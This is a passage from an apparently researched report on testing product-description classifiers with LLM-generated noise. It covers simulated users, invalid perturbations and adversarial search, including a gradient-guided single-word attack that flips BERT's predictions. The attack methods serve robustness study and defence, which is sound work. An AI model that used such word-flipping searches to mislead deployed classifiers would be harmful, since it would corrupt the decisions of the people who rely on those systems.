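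The 45% rate results from the task, which required annotators to remove at least 20 characters from every sentence. Gorman and colleagues expected this to produce more abbreviations than would occur naturally, and they chose sentences with long words, which leave more to cut. The published counts come to only 12 or 13 deleted letters per sentence, so the annotators evidently didn't always reach the minimum. Even at this rate, a second team could restore the original sentences with high accuracy. This casts some doubt on Gholamian and colleagues' reason for their 20% cap, that people wouldn't understand a more heavily abbreviated description.

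Ryu and colleagues cite two studies for more natural rates. In one, roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages departed from standard spelling. In the other, roughly a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from the researchers' vocabulary, but so were 17% of the words in edited English. Many of the missing words were presumably names, so the difference of about eight percentage points may better reflect the amount of unusual spelling. These figures cover typos and slang as well as abbreviations, and neither study looked at shipping records.

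### Has anyone compared the two directly?

One could give a language model the same sentences and instructions that Gorman and colleagues gave their annotators, then compare the model's abbreviations with the annotators'. No published study seems to have done this, or to have compared a model's typos with people's typos in the same text.

The closest comparison concerns programming mistakes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written programs for students' work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on average). But the model's errors were less varied. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of them, and boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step early, made up another 21.9%. The students' errors were more mixed and harder to recognise as a single misunderstanding,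 which seems to be why they scored lower. Reviewers of model-written noise could likewise find the abbreviation "mob." convincing because it is such a neat example.

Comparisons of human errors with rule-based ones are easier to find. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), common misspellings from Wikipedia hurt a language model's performance on maths problems less than random letter swaps did, partly because the misspellings left the numbers intact. The gap might be smaller in text without numbers.

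Most evidence about noise written by language models is indirect. It comes from search queries and simulated customers, and it suggests several ways generated variants could differ systematically from field data.

### Knowledge the user doesn't have

People searching for information don't yet know the answer, but a language model may have learned it in training. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's query included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

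To measure how often this happens, Ma and colleagues used a public collection of 100 search topics, each with a short backstory explaining what someone wants to know. Crowd workers had written 10,835 queries after reading only the backstories. Eight language models then wrote 77,004 queries on the same topics, using five different prompts.

A program split the queries into concepts (single words or phrases) and ignored generic ones. It flagged a concept as coming from the answer side if it was prominent in documents relevant to the topic but appeared neither in the backstory nor in any worker's query. Flagged concepts made up 7.40% of the non-generic concepts and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics.

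That average overstates the problem because two of the prompts gave the models material from relevant documents to check that the method could detect it.

| Prompt | Flagged share of concepts | Queries with a flagged concept |
|---|---|---|
| Backstory only | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Backstory, written as an expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| Backstory, with an instruction to avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% |
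| Backstory and document excerpts | 8.02% | – |
| Backstory and key terms from documents | 10.16% | – |

The expert prompt had the lowest share of flagged concepts only because its queries were longer, and more of its queries contained at least one flagged concept. The explicit instruction helped, but a fifth of the queries still had one.

The labels are also imprecise. Three annotators reviewed 220 flagged concepts and judged that an ordinary searcher would have needed research to know 45.5% of them. Ma and colleagues had set a target of 50% in advance. Including concepts that a searcher might know from personal experience raises the figure to 68.2%. If those rates hold for the three prompts without document material, the true share of answer-side concepts is about 2.5% to 3.1% by the strict standard and 3.8% to 4.7% by the looser one. Some of the other flags were mistakes, such as "fistula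 treatment", which the program flagged because the backstory contained both words but not side by side.

The study can't show how much more often models do this than people, because it counted a concept as answer-side only if no worker had used it. With more workers, some of the flagged concepts would probably have appeared in human queries too.

Selecting queries after generation worked better than changing the prompt. For each topic, Ma and colleagues had between 455 and 770 queries from the three prompts without document material, and they picked those with the fewest flagged concepts. In 99 of the 100 topics, the selected queries had no flagged concepts. The average flagged share was 0.06%, compared with 6.23% for randomly chosen queries. But they used the same labels to select the queries and to measure the result, so the selected queries may still contain answer-side knowledge that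 the labels miss. The method also needs a good supply of human queries for comparison, and a tester who had a similar supply of human-written text for shipping records would have less need for a generator.

Answer-side words can make a query easier for a search engine. Ma and colleagues scored the top ten results on a scale where 1 is best. For queries with one flagged concept, deleting it lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.117. Deleting flagged concepts lowered scores more than deleting the same number of other words. But across all queries, the share of flagged concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, so this kind of drift affected individual queries but had little effect on the overall results.

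In the product study, amputation only removes words, so it can't introduce new terms. GPT-4's extra knowledge can still affect which words survive, because the prompt includes the product's category and an instruction to keep the most important words. A clerk may have other priorities, such as fitting the text into a small box. If the box held 20 characters, the Samsung description would be cut to "Samsung ALC820 mobil", which looks more like a phone than a phone case. GPT-4 kept "phone case". Searching for added words wouldn't detect this difference. A tester could run the prompt with and without the category and compare how often the word that names the product survives, though GPT-4 would probably recognise a phone case without the category and keep the words that identify it.

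Clerks also rely on office knowledge that GPT-4 lacks, so they may use in-house codes or leave out details that everyone in their office takes for granted. GPT-4 can't reproduce those habits from a prompt based on a public catalogue entry.

A second language model may be a poor judge of what a clerk would know. Ma and colleagues asked six models to review the flagged concepts. Of the concepts that people thought would need research, the models classed 16% to 32% as common knowledge. The models agreed with one another much more than with the human annotators. A model may be more useful for judging whether a typo looks natural. Like the human judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash generally found Zhao and colleagues' keyboard-based typos more natural than those from a simpler program.

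### Text that is too tidy

Language models playing customers tend to write more neatly and fully than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models act as airline and retail customers. Both groups worked from the same 165 tasks and talked to the same AI agent.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
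|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same request with "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it didn't remember the order number. A classifier that reads customer messages would have far more context in GPT-4o's reply.

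The tidier messages probably made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The people were playing customers, so their messages may differ somewhat from those of customers with real problems.

This is indirect evidence about noisy variants, because the standard prompt didn't ask the models to write badly. In the product study, GPT-4 shortened text when explicitly told to. The 1.0% figure describes how GPT-4o writes by default, which matters most where a noise prompt leaves something unspecified. For example, the prompts for product descriptions don't mention typos, so the variants may have fewer typos than real records.

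*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers somewhat more direct evidence, from Chinese customer-service chats about cars, health care and other services. The researchers prompted models to use colloquial language that suited the customer's age, job and personality, but did not ask for typos. Annotators saw a real conversation next to a simulated one, decided which was real, and marked the signs that the other was simulated. They flagged between 93.8% and 98.8% of the conversations from three prompted models as lacking human imperfections, such as typos, filler words and unfinished sentences.

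These high figures partly reflect Chen and colleagues' instructions to annotators, which listed typos and fillers as signs of a human writer. But under the same instructions, annotators flagged only 12.2% of conversations from a small model fine-tuned on real chats. Further training that rewarded the model for following the course of real conversations lowered the figure to 3.0%. A model can therefore learn this messiness from real text, even if asking for colloquial language doesn't produce it.

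The prompted models also put too much into one message. In one of the real chats, a car buyer asked in separate messages about the minimum down payment, which cars were available, and whether a test drive was possible, in that order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first message contained all three questions. A system that classifies a customer's first message would get only the down-payment question from the real buyer.

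More elaborate role-playing helps, but apparently not as much as real text. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained AI assistants with simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The one trained with an ordinary role-playing model was no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while the one trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. In an automatic benchmark, giving the role-playing model real opening messages and a range of personalities improved the assistant it trained, but that assistant still lost 58.5% of its comparisons with the one trained with the fine-tuned model. Using a larger role-playing model brought little or no improvement. The study measured how useful the simulated users were for training, not how closely their writing resembled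 real messages, so this evidence is even more indirect.

Generated noise can also be too evenly spread. Some clerks presumably abbreviate heavily and others hardly at all, while a single prompt with a 20% cap tends to add a similar amount of noise to each description. This can change the test result even if the average amount of noise is right. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of clean descriptions right, 90% of those with one abbreviation and 40% of those with four. If every description has one abbreviation, its accuracy is 90%. If a quarter of the descriptions have four and the rest have none, the average is still one per description, but accuracy falls to about 81%.

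*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) builds in some of this variation. Each simulated member of hospital staff gets a random typo rate, so some make more mistakes than others throughout a patient's records. A rule-based program adds the typos, and a language model adds the abbreviations. The researchers first tried to insert abbreviations automatically from a clinician's list, but some had meanings too complex for simple substitution. Matching the typo rates to a real hospital would require measuring how often its staff make mistakes.

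The generator's settings can make its output more uniform too. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite search queries for different kinds of user. At low temperatures, the rewrites varied much less and often became repetitive, so the researchers set the temperature to 1. A model generating noisy product descriptions at a low temperature might shorten "mobile" to "mob." in thousands of them, and the test would then mostly measure whether the classifier can read that abbreviation.

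### Noise that is too heavy or the wrong kind

A model asked for more human-like flaws can overcorrect. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found, and tried it on 50 tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

| Share of customer messages | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
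|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but uncertainty rose to twice the human level. Emotional messages became rarer despite a request for frustration in the prompt, and dashes became more common without being requested. On a 100-point scale of overall similarity to people, the model's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and Zhou and colleagues don't rule out that prompting can work. Still, a tester who changes the prompt to fix one visible flaw in the variants should check that nothing else has got worse.

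Alaofi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for noise directly, using one prompt that told it to misspell words in a query and another that told it to change only the word order. In automatic checks, 80% of the misspelled queries and 69% of the reordered ones met the requirements. When reordering, GPT-4 sometimes added or removed words, mostly minor ones such as "the". This might not matter for a long product description, but a test meant to isolate the effect of word order would also measure the effect of the added or removed words.

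Alaofi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write search queries as a child, with misspellings. Search engines did worse on these queries than on almost any others, probably because of the spelling. The researchers didn't compare the queries with ones children had written, so the poor results could reflect a real problem for children or just an exaggerated imitation of their spelling.

The clearest case of implausible noise is the junk text that Huang and colleagues requested with their "aggressive corruption" prompt. In the sample that begins "i'm woRKiNg onnn a prOjeKTT", seven of the first ten words have unusual spelling or capitals, not counting the lower-case "i'm". That is nearly three times the rate in text messages. The combination is also odd. People write "2" to save effort, stretch a word for emphasis, and swap letters for digits to get past a filter or as a joke, but few would have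 a reason to do all of these in one sentence, and "prOjeKTT" takes more effort to type than "project". Huang and colleagues wanted obvious junk, but a similar prompt would imitate ordinary users poorly.

A numerical setting doesn't guarantee a realistic amount of noise either. Ryu and colleagues treat 0.3 as closest to real user text and 1.0 as an upper limit, but at 0.3 their combined noise altered 47% of words, almost twice the share of non-standard spellings in text messages. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the changes affected only capitals or punctuation. Still, the share of altered words is a better guide to realism than the setting.

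If GPT-4 roughly follows the 20% cap, excessive abbreviation is unlikely in the product study. Amputation is a bigger concern because it removes so much of a long description.

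## When does a perturbation change the right answer?

Each variant keeps the label of the original description, even if the words that determined its class have gone. From "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown", a generator could produce any of these:

| Variant | What a reader would conclude | Effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| samsung alc820 mobile phone | It's a phone | The class has changed |
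| samsung alc820 brown | It could be almost anything Samsung makes | Nobody can determine the class |
| smsng alc820 mbl phn cs | It's a phone case, after some effort | The class is the same but harder to see |

A classifier that fails on "smsng alc820 mbl phn cs" has made a real mistake. The other two variants are invalid because the label Mobile Phone Cases no longer follows from the text. A tester could relabel "samsung alc820 mobile phone" as a phone, but no class is right for "samsung alc820 brown".

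Abbreviating a word, like deleting one, can make a text ambiguous. For example, "printer cart." could mean a printer cartridge or a cart for a printer.

In customs work, the correct class depends on the goods. If the box holds a phone case, classifying it as a phone is wrong, however misleading the description. Invalid variants can therefore help estimate how often the whole system will make errors, provided users really send such text. It makes sense to score them separately, because they can't measure how accurately the classifier labels the text it receives.

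Preserving a text's class is also different from preserving its meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) shows the reverse, with an attack that changed "the us and china" to "the us and porcelain" in a customer review. The sentence no longer makes sense, but the right answer is the same because the classifier's task was to guess the writer's gender.

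### What a few invalid variants do to the score

Suppose 5% of variants are invalid and always count as errors, and the classifier fails on 10% of the valid ones. With $v$ as the invalid share and $e$ as the failure rate on valid variants, the share of recorded errors that are invalid is

$$\frac{v}{v+(1-v)e}=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.10}\approx 34\%$$

The better the classifier, the larger this share becomes:

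| Failure rate on valid variants | Recorded error rate | Share of errors that are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 72% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 15% |

In the product study, GPT-4 made about 200 mistakes on the 5,000 combined Icecat variants and DeBERTaV3 made about 1,665. If 100 of the variants were invalid and both models were marked wrong on all of them, they would account for half of GPT-4's mistakes but only 6% of DeBERTaV3's. Removing them would cut GPT-4's error rate from 4% to about 2% and leave DeBERTaV3's almost unchanged.

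A test can also count an invalid variant as a success. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) deals with text whose meaning has flipped while the model's answer stays the same. If a classifier still answers Mobile Phone Cases for "samsung alc820 mobile phone", the test marks the answer correct, though the classifier may have ignored the missing word. Checking only the recorded errors would miss these cases.

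### Ways to check the label

The most direct check is to have people label the variants without seeing the originals, because someone who has just read "mobile phone case" may mentally supply "case" when a variant omits it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants to judge whether film and service reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks were positive or negative. No participant saw two versions of the same review. Participants' answers matched the dataset's label for 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of unaltered ones. Because people disagreed with the label on 11% of unaltered reviews, the 28% disagreement on altered ones does not show that 28% were invalid.

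The true share of invalid reviews depends on how the alterations changed them. Suppose people label valid altered reviews as reliably as unaltered ones, and let $s$ be the valid share. If every invalid review had switched to the opposite sentiment, then $0.888s+0.112(1-s)=0.719$, so about 22% are invalid. If every invalid review had become meaningless and people were guessing, then $0.888s+0.5(1-s)=0.719$, so about 44% are invalid. The second share is higher because, with only two classes, guesses match the original label half the time, so each invalid review lowers accuracy less.

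With 370 product classes, annotators are unlikely to guess the right one by chance, but the task is harder, and annotators in the product study misclassified about a quarter of the descriptions even when the text was clean. Relabelling perturbed text is informative only if people also label clean text under the same conditions.

It also helps to hide the classifier's results from reviewers, who may look harder for a fault in the text if they know that the classifier failed. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, three graduate researchers checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of alteration or the models' scores. They found that 99.2% of the solutions padded with extra steps kept the same final answer, but only 96.4% kept valid reasoning. Removing invalid solutions left 4,687 of the study's original 5,000.

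A small check can miss a damaging number of invalid variants. If a tester examines 100 random variants and finds none invalid, the true rate of invalid variants could still be about 3%. If the classifier fails on 10% of valid variants, a 3% rate would mean that nearly a quarter of the recorded errors come from invalid variants. Examining 100 of the recorded errors as well would probably reveal the problem.

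Another check is to have people restore the full text, as the product study did for abbreviations. This finds unreadable short forms, but a reader who can't expand "brwn" could still know the class. It works badly for amputation because readers can't tell from "samsung alc820 mobile phone" that a word is missing.

#### Automatic checks

A program can filter variants with fewer resources by rejecting any whose embedding is too far from the original's, but the similarity threshold is hard to choose. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, although both attacks already used similarity thresholds. When the researchers raised one attack's thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under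 20%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, since a strict filter also rejects good variants.

No single threshold suits every kind of change. Deleting "case" leaves most of the description intact, so the edit may pass a similarity check. Conversely, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that a filter may reject a film review containing "chancs" and "takke", even though people make such typos and the meaning is clear. They compared automatic scores with annotators' verdicts and found that sentence similarity, grammar and perplexity all failed to reliably separate valid from invalid variants. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that the similarity models can themselves be attacked, so a search for variants that pass such a model may find ones it has scored wrongly.

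A large language model can act as the judge instead, and would probably notice that a phone isn't a phone case. But testers often ask it whether two texts mean the same thing, which is the wrong question when part of the text has been removed, because dropping "Brown" changes the meaning but not the class. It would be better to show the judge only the variant and ask for its class, with "can't tell" as an option. Even then, the judge may make the same mistakes as the generator, or recognise "alc820" from its training data and name a class that the rest of the text doesn't support. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied language models as judges of other models' output, found that the judges' false positives can inflate an attack's measured success, especially when the attack makes many attempts.

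### Sampling and searching

Gholamian and colleagues sample noise in their test, with one variant of each kind per description. An attack instead tries many variants of the same text and counts a success as soon as one registers as an error. Invalid variants also register as errors, so they accumulate among the attack's successes.

Suppose again that 5% of variants are invalid, independently of one another, and that the classifier never fails on a valid one. The table shows the share of descriptions for which the search would find no apparent failure.

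| Variants tried per description | Recorded accuracy of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A 5% invalid rate is a tolerable flaw in a sampled test, but it makes the result of a long search meaningless.

Real attacks often have much higher rates. Chen and colleagues had annotators check the output of three well-known attacks, based on context, synonyms and typos, and found that only 25.5%, 20.0% and 31.5% of the samples were valid. In their own tests, they varied the amount of damage and checked 50 variants that had fooled the classifier at each level. These are the shares the annotators considered valid:

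| Amount altered | Typos (share of characters) | Synonyms (share of words) | Word endings (share of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 44% | 100% |
| 10% | 94% | 32% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% | 98% |

Changing a word's ending, as in "watch" to "watched", is almost always safe, but most successful synonym swaps are invalid even at the mildest level. To address this, Chen and colleagues give the mildest level half the weight in the final score, which works fairly well for typos but doesn't fix the synonym test.

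Even the 96% for mild typos is less reassuring than it looks. At that level, RoBERTa's average accuracy was 90.1%, so 9.9% of variants caused errors. If 4% of those were invalid, that is only 0.4% of all variants. But with 100 variants of each sentence, about a third of sentences would have at least one invalid variant that counted as an error. The worst-case accuracy of 35.5% may therefore be somewhat too low, while the average is hardly affected. (This assumes that invalid variants are spread evenly across sentences, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

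### A search that changes one word

The MIT work that Chandler described is a good example of searching. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many successful attacks changed only one word, often the same one. For instance, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology news. The researchers set out to measure how much each word could mislead a classifier.

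For a word $w$, they define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified sentences whose predicted class changes when $w$ replaces one of the existing words, in at least one position. Their robustness measure, $\rho$, is the share of all sentence–word pairs for which no position works. If $V$ is the vocabulary, the two are related by

$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

In an example with two sentences and a vocabulary of four words, one word can flip both sentences ($\kappa=1$), another can flip one ($\kappa=0.5$), and the other two can flip neither ($\kappa=0$). The average $\kappa$ is 0.375, so $\rho$ is 0.625, which is the fraction of word-sentence pairs (five out of eight) in which the word cannot flip the sentence.

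Neither measure depends on whether a perturbation changes the text's meaning. Replacing "great" with "awful" may turn a positive film review into a negative one, but a classifier that correctly changes its answer still lowers $\rho$. A classifier that gave every review the same answer would score 100%, higher than one that labelled every review correctly.

#### Finding the words

Trying 30,000 words in every position of every sentence is slow. For BERT, it took 197 hours on a graphics processor for a set of news stories and 115 hours for film reviews. Xu and colleagues' shortcut hides one word of a sentence at a time and uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how its output responds to small changes in the input, to estimate the effect of each possible replacement:

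$$u_w^{(k)}=\log f(y\mid s_k)+\langle \nabla \log f(y\mid s_k),\; e_w-e_{\text{mask}}\rangle$$

Here $s_k$ is the sentence with word $k$ hidden, and $f(y\mid s_k)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. The second term estimates how the logarithm of that probability would change if the embedding of $w$, written $e_w$, replaced the blank's embedding, $e_{\text{mask}}$. A low $u$ marks a promising replacement. The program tries the most promising ones on the real classifier until a set number fail in a row, then tries words that have already flipped many other sentences of the same class. Because it can miss successful changes, it may underestimate $\kappa$ and overestimate $\rho$.

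The attack uses only the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$. It tries them in different positions in a sentence until it finds 50 versions that change the prediction or runs out of options, then picks the version that scores best on similarity and fluency.

#### Checking the meaning

The paper describes simpler checks than the language-model judge in Chandler's account. An attack counts as successful only if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two sentences exceeds 0.8. BERT measures fluency through perplexity. The formula for picking the best version is

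$$3\times\text{similarity}-20\times\frac{\text{perplexity of the new sentence}}{\text{perplexity of the original}}$$

A rise of 0.15 in the perplexity ratio counts against a version as much as a fall in similarity from 1 to 0. Fluency therefore largely determines which version is chosen, and the 0.8 threshold provides most of the protection against changes in meaning.

Human raters then checked a sample of the results. The table compares the single-word attack with two older attacks that can change several words, all against BERT. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks in which raters found the original label still applied.

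| | Success rate | Label preserved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, single-word attack | 82.7% | 87% | 72% |
| News, CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 69% |
| News, TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 52% |
| Film reviews, single-word attack | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |
| Film reviews, CLARE | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |

On news, CLARE has the highest success rate, but the single-word attack has a higher rate than CLARE after this correction. The corrected rates are rough, because raters may have disagreed with some labels for reasons unrelated to the attack, and a search that had to discard an invalid success might have gone on to find a valid one. But the main result still holds after the correction, since a single word could make BERT misclassify most of the sentences it had classified correctly.

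The weakness is also spread across much of the vocabulary. When Xu and colleagues tried every replacement on BERT, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news stories and 12.4% of the film reviews. The top 0.1% of words could flip as much as 38.7% of the news stories and 49.4% of the reviews. Chandler seems to misread the 49.4% figure in stating that a thousandth of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals. With $\rho$ at 83.8% for film reviews, the average word flips 16.2% of them. Even if the top 0.1% of words could flip every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all successful sentence–word pairs.

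Retraining on single-word changes made BERT harder to attack and raised $\rho$ to 99.8% on the film reviews it had trained on. That may be too high, because if almost no word can change the prediction, the classifier may have learned to ignore some words that should change it.

### Does it matter if the text looks odd?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each review or a computer had altered it. They suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. But the attacks that aroused the least suspicion weren't always the ones that preserved the label:

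| | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA (evolutionary search) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov (greedy search) | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| CLARE (words suggested by a language model) | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE (words suggested by a language model) | 55.4% | 50.6% |

BAE's perturbed reviews looked more natural than most, but people labelled them only slightly more accurately than chance. A likely reason is that a language model predicts words that fit the context, so it can replace "great" with "terrible" in "a great film" and reverse the correct label.

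These human evaluations don't agree well. Participants in this study labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly, a far higher share than of CLARE's, while Xu and colleagues' raters judged that CLARE preserved the label more often than TextFooler. The studies used different texts and asked different questions, so a validity figure from one may not apply to another.

People are also less certain about whether a text has been altered than a yes-or-no question suggests. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The average was 2.05 for original reviews and 2.42 for altered ones. Raters gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. Of the 315 texts that three people rated,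 all three agreed on only 43. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figure for altered reviews rises to 71%, which Tonni and colleagues consider closer to Dyrmishi and colleagues' result, but the figure for originals also rises, to 61%.

Readers notice changes more easily when they can see the original alongside. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations*, raters saw both versions with the altered words highlighted, and judged only 17.1% of film reviews and 9.8% of customer reviews "very close" to the original. Replacing names, such as "china" with "porcelain", made the texts seem further apart.

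Whether a change needs to go unnoticed depends on the purpose of the test. The demand for invisible changes comes from image research, where an attack can alter pixels without anyone noticing. In text, any change to the wording is visible. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that attackers don't always need to hide their changes, since readers can often understand a visibly altered message. Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that some attacks depend on looking genuine. A phishing email full of strange wording, for example, may pass a filter but fail to deceive its reader.

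Odd-looking text is not a problem in itself in a test of ordinary noise. For example, "samsung alc820 mob. phone case" is a good test item despite the awkward abbreviation. "Samsung alc820 mobile phone" looks cleaner, but its label is wrong because removing "case" changes the product being described.

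## Do the results hold for real users' text, and how can a tester find out?

Gholamian and colleagues did not publish any classifier's accuracy on real shipping records, so nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check whether DeBERTaV3 does as badly on real records as on GPT-4's variants. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, where researchers have compared artificial changes to text with changes that people made for their own reasons.

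### Edited Wikipedia passages

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, studied reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. Many of the standard tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. For successive versions of a paragraph, the researchers treated the older one as the original and the newer one as the perturbed text, and left the questions and answer key unchanged. They kept a passage only if the listed answers to at least one question still appeared in the new version. They included edits of any kind, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had used Wikipedia edits only to replace single words.

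The edits barely affected 16 fine-tuned models from the BERT family. Their scores fell by a relative 0.2% to 1.0% on one version of SQuAD, a popular test, and by 0.4% to 1.5% on a later version that adds unanswerable questions. The largest fall for any question type was 3.06%, for one model on the later version's answerable questions. On the unanswerable questions, 10 of the 16 models improved slightly.

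DeBERTaV3's relative drop on the combined product variants was about ten times that maximum. One likely reason is that many edits to a paragraph of more than 500 characters miss the sentence that matters, while a seven-word product description has no other sentences to edit. Wu and colleagues compared questions that at least one model got wrong only after the edit with questions that every model got right both before and after it. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the first group and 71.5% of the second, while the type of edit made little difference.

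Larger models were also affected. Wu and colleagues searched for SQuAD questions that the fine-tuned models failed after an edit, and gave them to generative models. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. The largest relative drop was 28%, for Falcon-7B. These figures are not comparable with the 1% to 3% above, because the researchers picked the questions for their difficulty. The results show that different kinds of model share some weaknesses, but they do not measure how often an ordinary edit causes an error.

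On seven other datasets, without that selection, 13 open models lost an average of 3.9% of their original score on yes-or-no questions and 22.2% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Faulty labels could explain some of the DROP losses, because the filter only checks that the answer still appears in the passage, and an edited number can change the result of a sum. Annotators checked 210 edited passages that had caused failures on SQuAD and found 86% of them valid.

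Edited encyclopedia text is an imperfect stand-in for the noise in users' text. Wikipedia's editors mostly try to improve an article, and the newer version served as the perturbed one, so the perturbed passage was often better written than the original. A shipping clerk writes quickly for a reader who knows the context, and nobody edits the text afterwards. The edits also changed only the passage, whereas a user would type the question. The small drops are therefore weak evidence about how a classifier would handle "mob." or a missing product name.

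#### Training on real and artificial changes

Wu and colleagues also added about 5,300 edited passages to the training data and retested six fine-tuned models on the difficult questions. The table gives results for three of them on the first set. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| | F1, original passage | F1, edited passage | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
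| DistilBERT | 70.5 | 47.6 | 32.4% |
| DistilBERT, retrained | 63.4 | 51.9 | 18.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 | 78.5 | 15.2% |
| DeBERTa-large, retrained | 91.8 | 81.5 | 11.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 79.5 | 11.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, retrained | 87.2 | 76.5 | 12.2% |

DistilBERT's relative drop nearly halved, but more because it got 7 points worse on the original passages than because it got 4 points better on the edited ones. RoBERTa-large got worse on both sets of passages.

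The researchers then tried 13 kinds of artificial change to letters and words. Training on these also helped with the real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. But in Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, training on keyboard typos had barely helped with human mistakes. Artificial changes apparently don't have to resemble real ones to help in training, though they may not help with every task.

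Adding abbreviated and amputated descriptions to DeBERTaV3's training data would therefore be worth trying. But the developer would have to measure the improvement on field data, because a classifier that has learned GPT-4's abbreviations will do better on a test written by GPT-4 even if no clerk uses them.

### Imitating human attacks

In an earlier study, *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a generator does better when it has human examples to learn from. They used two collections of text that people had written over several rounds to fool classifiers. One collection targeted hate speech detection, and the other targeted inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither.

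The researchers fine-tuned a language model, T5, on the human attacks from one round and used it to generate more attacks. They added these to a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on human attacks from later rounds. In the simpler version, called direct imitation, T5 learns to write the attacked part of a text from the rest of the text and the correct label. The other version, ICE, adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards the correct label.

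| Inference accuracy (%) | Same round | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| + TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| + BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| + ICE, trained on ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| + direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| + ICE, trained on human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words in the human attacks but don't learn from them. They lowered accuracy in the first two columns and raised it only slightly in the third. Learning from human attacks raised accuracy much more, but even the best results are poor, since guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. ICE trained on ordinary examples also helped a little in the later rounds, even though it hadn't seen human attacks.

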